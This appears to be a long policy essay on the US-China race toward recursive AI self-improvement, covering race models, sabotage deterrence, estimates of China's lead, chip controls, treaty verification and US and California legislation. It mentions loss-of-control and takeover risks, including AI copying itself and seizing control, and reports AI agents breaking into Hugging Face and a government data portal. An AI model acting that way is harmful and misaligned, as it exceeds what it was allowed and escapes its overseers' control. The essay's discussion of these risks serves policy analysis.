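If a second country's RSI adds no further damage, the last row of the table never applies, and a country whose rival is certain to proceed should always join in. There is no Prisoner's Dilemma in that case either. Below 1, both sides gain from RSI, and above 1, each needs only assurance that the other will hold back.

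### Cutting corners to win

In Conitzer's game, RSI is equally dangerous whoever does it and however fast they go. An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models the pressure to be careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner took 70% of the possible precautions, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

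The model also includes a number for enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. People who think coming second would end the free world hold roughly the latter view.

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

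| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, fear of losing makes the race more dangerous. When two teams are half as averse to losing, the risk falls in every column. A president who tells his country that the winner takes everything would, by the same reasoning, make a disaster more likely whoever wins. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or capability on such a scale.

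The model's strangest result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If the leading team can see that another is close behind, it drops more precautions to stay in front. This seems to count against audits and published measurements, but teams in the model choose their precautions only once and can't respond to what others do.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting companies respond to each other. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is for them to pace themselves, even without a government forcing them to. In between,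 either outcome is possible.

Suppose that racing would increase both companies' profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing company does. If they kept pace with safety instead, their profits would grow by 10% a year. That is better for both companies only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year. This threshold is appallingly high because the companies in the model care only about losing their own profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

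In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its newest AI for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Armstrong and colleagues are probably right that competitors in a close race rush more when they can see each other's progress. But governments and companies watch each other and react, so the later model is more realistic in this respect.

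Trust matters as well as information. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange and examines what happens when each company suspects that the other might never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster strikes, even though two rational companies would both prefer to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust, a company that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first.

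People do behave somewhat like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it built up a risk for the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The paper concludes that people chose unsafe development partly because they had started that way, because their opponent did, or because they feared falling behind, rather than from a liking for risk alone. But the participants endangered only themselves, and a government might behave differently when millions of lives depend on its choice.

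### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rivals would ignore a voluntary moratorium, but they don't conclude that America should race, because they expect a race to provoke sabotage. A country close to superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate everybody. Its rivals would have good reason to stop the project either way. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

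A rival could begin by spying. It could then bribe insiders or hack the training process so that the finished model performed badly. Later, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

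Such threats could change the outcome of Conitzer's game. At an *r* of 3/4, a player that goes first alone gains 0.25. Suppose its rival disables half of such projects, and the victim loses 0.5 each time. Going first then loses 0.125 on average, so refraining is better. Deterrence would then provide the enforcement that a Prisoner's Dilemma needs, without requiring a treaty.

A country that restrained its own companies would have some protection, because it could still threaten a rival that didn't do the same. The national-security objection tends to assume that a country can avoid falling behind its rivals only by building the technology first.

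However, the threat works only if a country can tell which projects to attack. A data centre doing RSI looks much like one serving customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and other openness to avoid mistakes. They reject a moratorium because nobody can verify compliance, but their own plan needs much of the same information. They can fairly reply that a spy doesn't need the other side's permission, and they think hacking a company's Slack or its employees' iPhones would usually be enough.

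Sabotage may also only delay a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium. An attack on a nuclear power's most valuable data centres could also start a war, so the plan includes building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on which actions count as escalation. A plan that needs these precautions is hardly a safe alternative to negotiation, though it may be better than an unrestrained race.

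### Does racing make a country safer?

Supporters of racing have some good arguments besides the fear of defeat, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set them out fairly. Powerful AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it earlier would be a benefit. Slowing down AI could also hold back safety research, as Dean Ball argues bans would. One could add that the country in front has more freedom to be careful than a country trying to catch up.

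But a country determined to win whatever the risk won't use that freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They also think that a country which went all out for fully automated AI research would probably lose control of it, so the United States could stay ahead of China and still lose control of its own AI.

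Racing could also help the rival directly. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting American companies' AI models from the world's best spies would take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the Chinese researchers those companies depend on. If they are right, the United States might do the dangerous work first and then have the result stolen, which would leave it with a much shorter lead than the race's supporters expect.

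The winner might not dominate everyone, either. A country might gain overwhelming cyberweapons and drones while its rivals still had nuclear missiles it couldn't stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a complete monopoly on power. Anthropic has argued that recursive improvement alone wouldn't immediately change how factories, markets or societies work. The longer those effects take, the more time the second-place country has to catch up, and the smaller *d* becomes.

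Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they deny that any rival is certain to, partly because each country's behaviour influences the other's. In the extended game, if the United States raced, Chinese officials would assign a higher probability *p* to American RSI and so have more reason to start their own. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing, even its supporters would rather neither side raced than both.

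When they wrote this in 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI was already under way. That view is harder to defend now that the American president describes AI as a contest with one winner. But their main point still holds, because a race can speed up or slow down after it has begun. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told AP that he hoped people in China facing the same problems would agree to slow down together.

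### What the models leave out

Unlike America and China, the players in Conitzer's model are identical. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows one company to be ahead. In the restrained outcome it studies, the leader eventually pauses while the follower keeps racing to catch up. The pause makes sense in the model because only the leader's AI creates the danger, but it would be very hard to get Washington to accept, since Trump's aim is to stay ahead. How long the United States could safely wait depends on the size of its lead.

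In most of the models, both sides also know how dangerous RSI is, but in reality nobody does. If Chinese leaders thought that *r* was 1/4, they would go ahead however much America reassured them, and it would be more useful to show them evidence of the danger. When developers disagree about the danger, the least worried one decides whether RSI starts. Suppose that RSI is too dangerous for anyone to start, but that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this problem by its usual name, the "unilateralist's curse", and warns that races also encourage secrecy, which would make such misjudgements harder to correct.

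Companies and countries have different interests. Trump said in late September that AI executives would prevent a disaster because "their companies are at stake", Common Dreams reported. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they could slow down whenever they liked. They are right that a company that expected to be ruined would stop by itself, but a company can lose no more than it owns, even if the damage to its country is greater. Suppose that RSI would earn a company $1 trillion and do $1.5 trillion of expected damage to its country, of which the company would have to pay $200 billion. The company would gain by going ahead, even though the country would be better off stopping it.

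Even if the US government is sure China will proceed, it has a reason to regulate American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also racing each other, and American courts can enforce a limit on all three. The limit would shrink the US lead over China, but it would remove the pressure to cut corners that comes from domestic competitors.

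## How large is the lead, and could rivals check each other's restraint?

The national-security objection rests partly on measurable facts. The United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead in AI if China is a year behind, but not if China is only weeks behind. If each country could see what the other was doing, neither would have to trust the other to hold back.

### How far behind is China?

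Most estimates of the lead compare the best American models with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from Chinese companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap only roughly measures the distance between the two countries, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

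In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 (from the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. These figures cover only hacking, and AISI cautions that they don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

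| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

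The newest figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July estimate from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the two models similar in overall ability.

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind, but CAISI included private tests that no developer could have prepared for. On a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of rebuilding a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI works for one of the two rivals, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. DeepSeek itself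 says in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Press accounts vary even more. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries at around 3%. A percentage like that is a poor measure of the lead in time, because the last 3% near the top of a test can take many months to gain.

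All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released, which matter most for RSI. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months to the American lead to account for them, though that is one writer's guess. Six to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the overall lead, and four months a cautious one.

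### China's chips

China's biggest disadvantage is in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates, as reported by ChinaTalk, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made in 2026 used Chinese memory.

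Chinese companies still depend heavily on American chips. They have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabelled banned chips with an invented brand, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. But Chinese companies get most of their foreign computing power by renting it, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. American rules long allowed this. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

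On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it lacked chips. The article suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a projection, and DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei chips.

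Export controls matter to the national-security objection because they can help protect a lead without racing, yet some prominent advocates of racing have wanted to relax them. 80,000 Hours notes that David Sacks said "every month counts" with a lead of six to nine months, but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad as the White House's AI adviser. The case for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that delaying American research by a few months would be a disaster.

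### Copying and theft

The Institute for Progress estimates that American computing power alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that, 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. The 6.5-month figure is a rough estimate based on little evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign middlemen, and some sell their customers' conversations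 as training data.

Stealing a model's weights would be much worse, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said after the November elections that it seemed "entirely possible" the Chinese government was already doing this. He gave no evidence, and no one has publicly confirmed such a theft. If it is happening, even a model an American company keeps secret gives the United States no lead.

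### Chinese research and Chinese fears

There is much less information about how far Chinese laboratories have automated their own research. None is publicly known to have let an outside group examine its internal data, as Anthropic did with METR. Their models are good enough to help with code. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have copied most heavily, and are closest to the Americans, in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. CAISI's private software test, however, suggests they are still far behind.

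Chip shortages also limit how many experiments their agents can run. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so it has a good reason to automate and fewer people to check the results.

Chinese officials talk about loss of control more readily than President Trump does. In 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk that AI might copy itself, gather resources and try to seize control from people. Andrew Yao, probably China's most eminent computer scientist, signed the International Dialogues red line against unapproved self-improvement. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

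Such statements are easy to make, and a government that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. El Financiero judged in October that neither government seemed willing to slow down. But the statements are evidence against the premise that China will pursue RSI whatever the United States does, and they at least show that Chinese leaders know the argument for restraint.

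### How long would a lead last?

Suppose that two countries improve at the same speed, with one of them *L* months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction *s* of its old pace and the rival doesn't. Each month the rival gains 1 − *s* months of progress on the leader, so it catches up after:

months until the rival catches up = L ÷ (1 − s)

A four-month lead therefore lasts eight months if the leader slows to half speed.

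| Lead today | Leader at three-quarters speed | At half speed | At quarter speed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 28 months | 14 months | 9.3 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 36 months | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |

At the end of these periods the lead is gone. A government that wanted to keep three months of its lead should subtract three from *L* first. A seven-month lead would then allow eight months at half speed.

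The result depends on the rival's pace. If the rival automated its own research and sped up by half, a leader running at half speed would lose a four-month lead in four months, as quickly as if it had stopped and the rival had kept its original pace. If the leader were already improving twice as fast as the rival, it could halve its pace and keep its lead indefinitely. METR found roughly that doubling, but only at Anthropic. China also gains part of any American speed-up through copying.

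A rival gains less from copying when the leader slows down, because it has fewer new models to copy. Suppose the United States has a 6.5-month lead that would be 13 months without distillation, and it slows to half speed. If Chinese companies kept everything they had learned and continued at full pace on their own, they would catch up in 13 months. If their own chips could only support models 13 months behind the old American pace, catching up would take 26 months. The answer is probably somewhere in between. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it, and that it might lose none by delaying releases.

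A compute cap would reduce a company's lead once, not every year. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives about 3.3 months. A company that cut its research compute from 66% to 20% of the total, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would lose about 5.6 months. Cutting to 5%, the limit the AI Futures Project suggested, would remove about 12 months, nearly the whole lead. These estimates assume that research compute has the same effect as compute in general, which nobody has shown.

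None of this establishes how big a lead a government needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks many of them fear advantages that benchmarks don't show, such as China's electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is of little use for AI without chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If the US government always wants a bigger lead, export controls will never make a slowdown acceptable to it, however much they extend that lead.

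### How could two countries check an agreement?

A lead can allow a slowdown of perhaps a year or two. A longer slowdown needs an agreement, and the last premise of the national-security objection is that nobody could verify compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is among the most detailed attempts to show how verification could work. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023.

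First, each country would declare its data centres. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would move such clusters into monitored buildings. Satellites can find the biggest data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. But 16 chips draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars, so inspectors would need another way to find small clusters.

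That is why the second step is to track the chips themselves, from the factory to the monitored building. The register would have to be very accurate. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and the register missed 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could train a frontier model. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's sales records, and someone would have to find the chips that have already been smuggled.

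Third, inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas a model can answer customers on small separate groups of chips. Limiting the connections between groups could therefore prevent large training runs without disrupting service to customers. This would have worked better a few years ago, when pretraining used a larger share of compute. Pretraining is the stage that most needs these connections. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rises from about 5% to 55%. Much of post-training consists of models producing text, which looks a lot like serving customers.

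Inspectors could also check what the chips were used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector would later repeat part of the declared training run on trusted chips and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. If a developer had secretly used the chips for something else, the declared run would not account for all of their computing time.

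Chips could do part of this automatically, by reporting their location or blocking unauthorised jobs. But each side would suspect the other's hardware. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Both governments would also go on spying, and the draft lets members use what they learn to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

| Step | What exists | What is still research |
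|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Satellite images, power and planning records | Finding small clusters in ordinary buildings |
| Tracking chips | Export licences, sales and customs records | A full register that includes chips already sold |
| Telling training from use | Power and network readings from a cooperative owner | Monitors that a dishonest owner can't fool |
| Inspections | Decades of practice with nuclear sites and missiles | Repeating an AI company's work without learning its secrets |
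| On-chip mechanisms | Optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location | Tamper-proof records that both sides trust |
| Intelligence gathering | Satellites, hacking, informants | Spotting research by a few people and many agents |

Even if all of this worked, it would mainly verify limits on training. AI research is harder to verify because useful experiments can fit on eight chips, and because an AI agent doing research is just a model producing text. The draft treaty also bans dangerous research, but relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to enforce this. A foreign inspector can't protect Chinese engineers who speak up the way an American agency could protect American ones.

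A simpler agreement would have both countries switch off some of their chips. Inspectors could then count idle machines instead of judging what the running ones were doing. Negotiators would still have to decide how many chips each country could keep running. Equal totals would wipe out the American advantage, while equal percentage cuts would preserve it, so neither side would like the other's choice. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology now, so that an agreement is at least possible later.

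### How much checking was enough for missiles?

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk faced a problem much like telling AI training from ordinary use. The plant still legally made the long-range SS-25 missile, part of which closely resembled part of the banned SS-20. American inspectors stayed at the factory gate for years and X-rayed some of the containers leaving the plant, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

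The checks didn't catch everything. In 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had supplied banned SS-23 missiles to three of its allies and hadn't declared them. The treaty survived because a few dozen hidden missiles made little difference when each side had thousands of nuclear warheads. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, had described the aim as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. By that standard, verification was good enough until inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

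Nitze's standard depends on how fast a cheater can benefit, and for AI the size of the lead limits the time available to detect cheating and respond. Suppose the United States and China both pause when the United States is seven months ahead, and China then secretly resumes at its old pace. If American spies notice after three months, the United States has four months before China catches up. If RSI doubles the secret project's pace, the United States has two weeks. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and move more slowly, but a government can't count on that.

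China would not have this protection, because an American company that cheated would already be ahead. China would therefore need to detect cheating faster than the United States would, and it has more to fear from weak inspections.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have barely begun to cooperate on AI. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. They didn't even use the same name for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council calling it AI.

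In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could eventually help with verification, since countries that test models in the same way can compare results.

The meeting in Shenzhen added little, and public accounts of it mention no inspections, limits on computing power or pause in automated research. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover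 AI research. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without saying what they are. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The new chip rule had taken effect that week, over Beijing's objections. Both governments seem to want talks and an advantage at the same time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the modest September results might be about as much as the relationship can support. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

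Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the warning channel between Washington and Beijing could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia says that one of them got into a government health data portal. California requires companies to report critical incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government, so Washington could have no reports to pass on to Beijing.

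## Which of these tools could become law, and how soon?

For the next two years, the United States will have a Congress that may want to regulate AI and a president who doesn't. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets on 3 January.

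### What Congress can do despite a veto

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. If all 56 Democrats backed an AI bill, they would need four Republicans to join them. 80,000 Hours, which advocates strong AI rules, thinks they could probably get those votes, and names three Republican senators who have pushed for action: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn.

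Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. 80,000 Hours doubts that rules strong enough to be useful would get that many votes now. Its pessimism is fairly credible because it would like to believe otherwise.

A federal ban, licensing system or compute cap has little chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or something frightens a lot of Republicans. The Associated Press considered the Sanders-Casar ban unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The election removed that obstacle, but Trump's opposition remains. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

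Congress could attach some measures to bills the government can't easily do without, such as the annual defence bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him in January, both support adding limits on chip exports to this year's bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or renting them remotely. That could lengthen the American lead, but it wouldn't restrain any American developer. 80,000 Hours suggests using the same method to fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. A president can still veto a defence bill, as Trump did in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within days.

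Committees can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath. 80,000 Hours wants them to ask what models the companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. This would be a crude audit with no power to stop anything, but it could begin within weeks. Jeffries hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

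### What do voters want?

Americans seem to favour AI regulation, but the polls are much weaker evidence of their views on recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, including almost 80% of Republicans. The numbers match a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults from spring 2025. Gallup offered a choice between keeping rules "for AI safety and data security" even if development slows, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Some people may have picked the first option because they worry about their personal data. Gallup also ran the survey more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

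In a poll closer to the subject of a ban, 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which wants such a ban, commissioned the poll, and few respondents would have thought much about the question before.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. But this combines two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on automated research. In a September AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. Politicians could respond to much of this concern by regulating data centres without regulating AI research.

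### Would a federal law override the states?

The federal bill with the most support from both parties could weaken state regulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes.

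On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists these as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California then probably couldn't require the audits its experts recommend. The list doesn't mention compute caps or emergency shutdowns, so states might still be able to impose them, but a state that couldn't order audits would have trouble enforcing a cap.

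Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Under the summary she published on 19 November, the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. She hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

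The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that House Republicans hope to pass the summer version before 3 January, and that it would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Republicans would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to help when they can write their own bill in January. Wiblin, who wants strong Californian rules, says people in Washington have told him that overriding state law has almost no chance this session. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

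There are good reasons to want one national rulebook. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses. The small-business concern applies less to rules on recursive self-improvement, which would cover a handful of very rich companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed overriding state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

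The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In April 2026 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled, and the privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many important testing requirements. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the case as the task force's first win. The episode shows that a lawsuit can weaken a state law without a verdict, though California, which is richer and more determined than Colorado, may be harder to pressure.

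### California's three routes

California can move sooner because Trump cannot veto its bills. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes over from Gavin Newsom in January. Wiblin describes three ways to turn the experts' recommendations into law.

| Route | Votes needed in each house | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
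| Urgency bill | Two-thirds | The day the governor signs it |
| Special session called by the governor | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency bill without Republicans. But a few reluctant Democrats could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. The state constitution also bars urgency laws from creating a public office or changing an office's duties, which might give companies grounds to challenge a new regulator.

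A special session needs fewer votes but takes longer. If Newsom called one immediately and it finished by 31 December, the law would take effect around 1 April 2027. If Becerra called one that ran until the end of March, it would take effect around the end of June. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, has urged the governor to call a session or use powers he already has, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

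Becerra has promised to act in January and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". When he welcomed the recommendations, he named safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but, as Wiblin points out, not the cap on recursive self-improvement. He hasn't committed to the cap, though he may not oppose it.

The experts' report does "not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," according to a campaign called AI Special Session, which quotes it. Officials would hold the power to impose one in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign fears that evidence of that risk will come too late, so it wants the legislature to impose a cap now.

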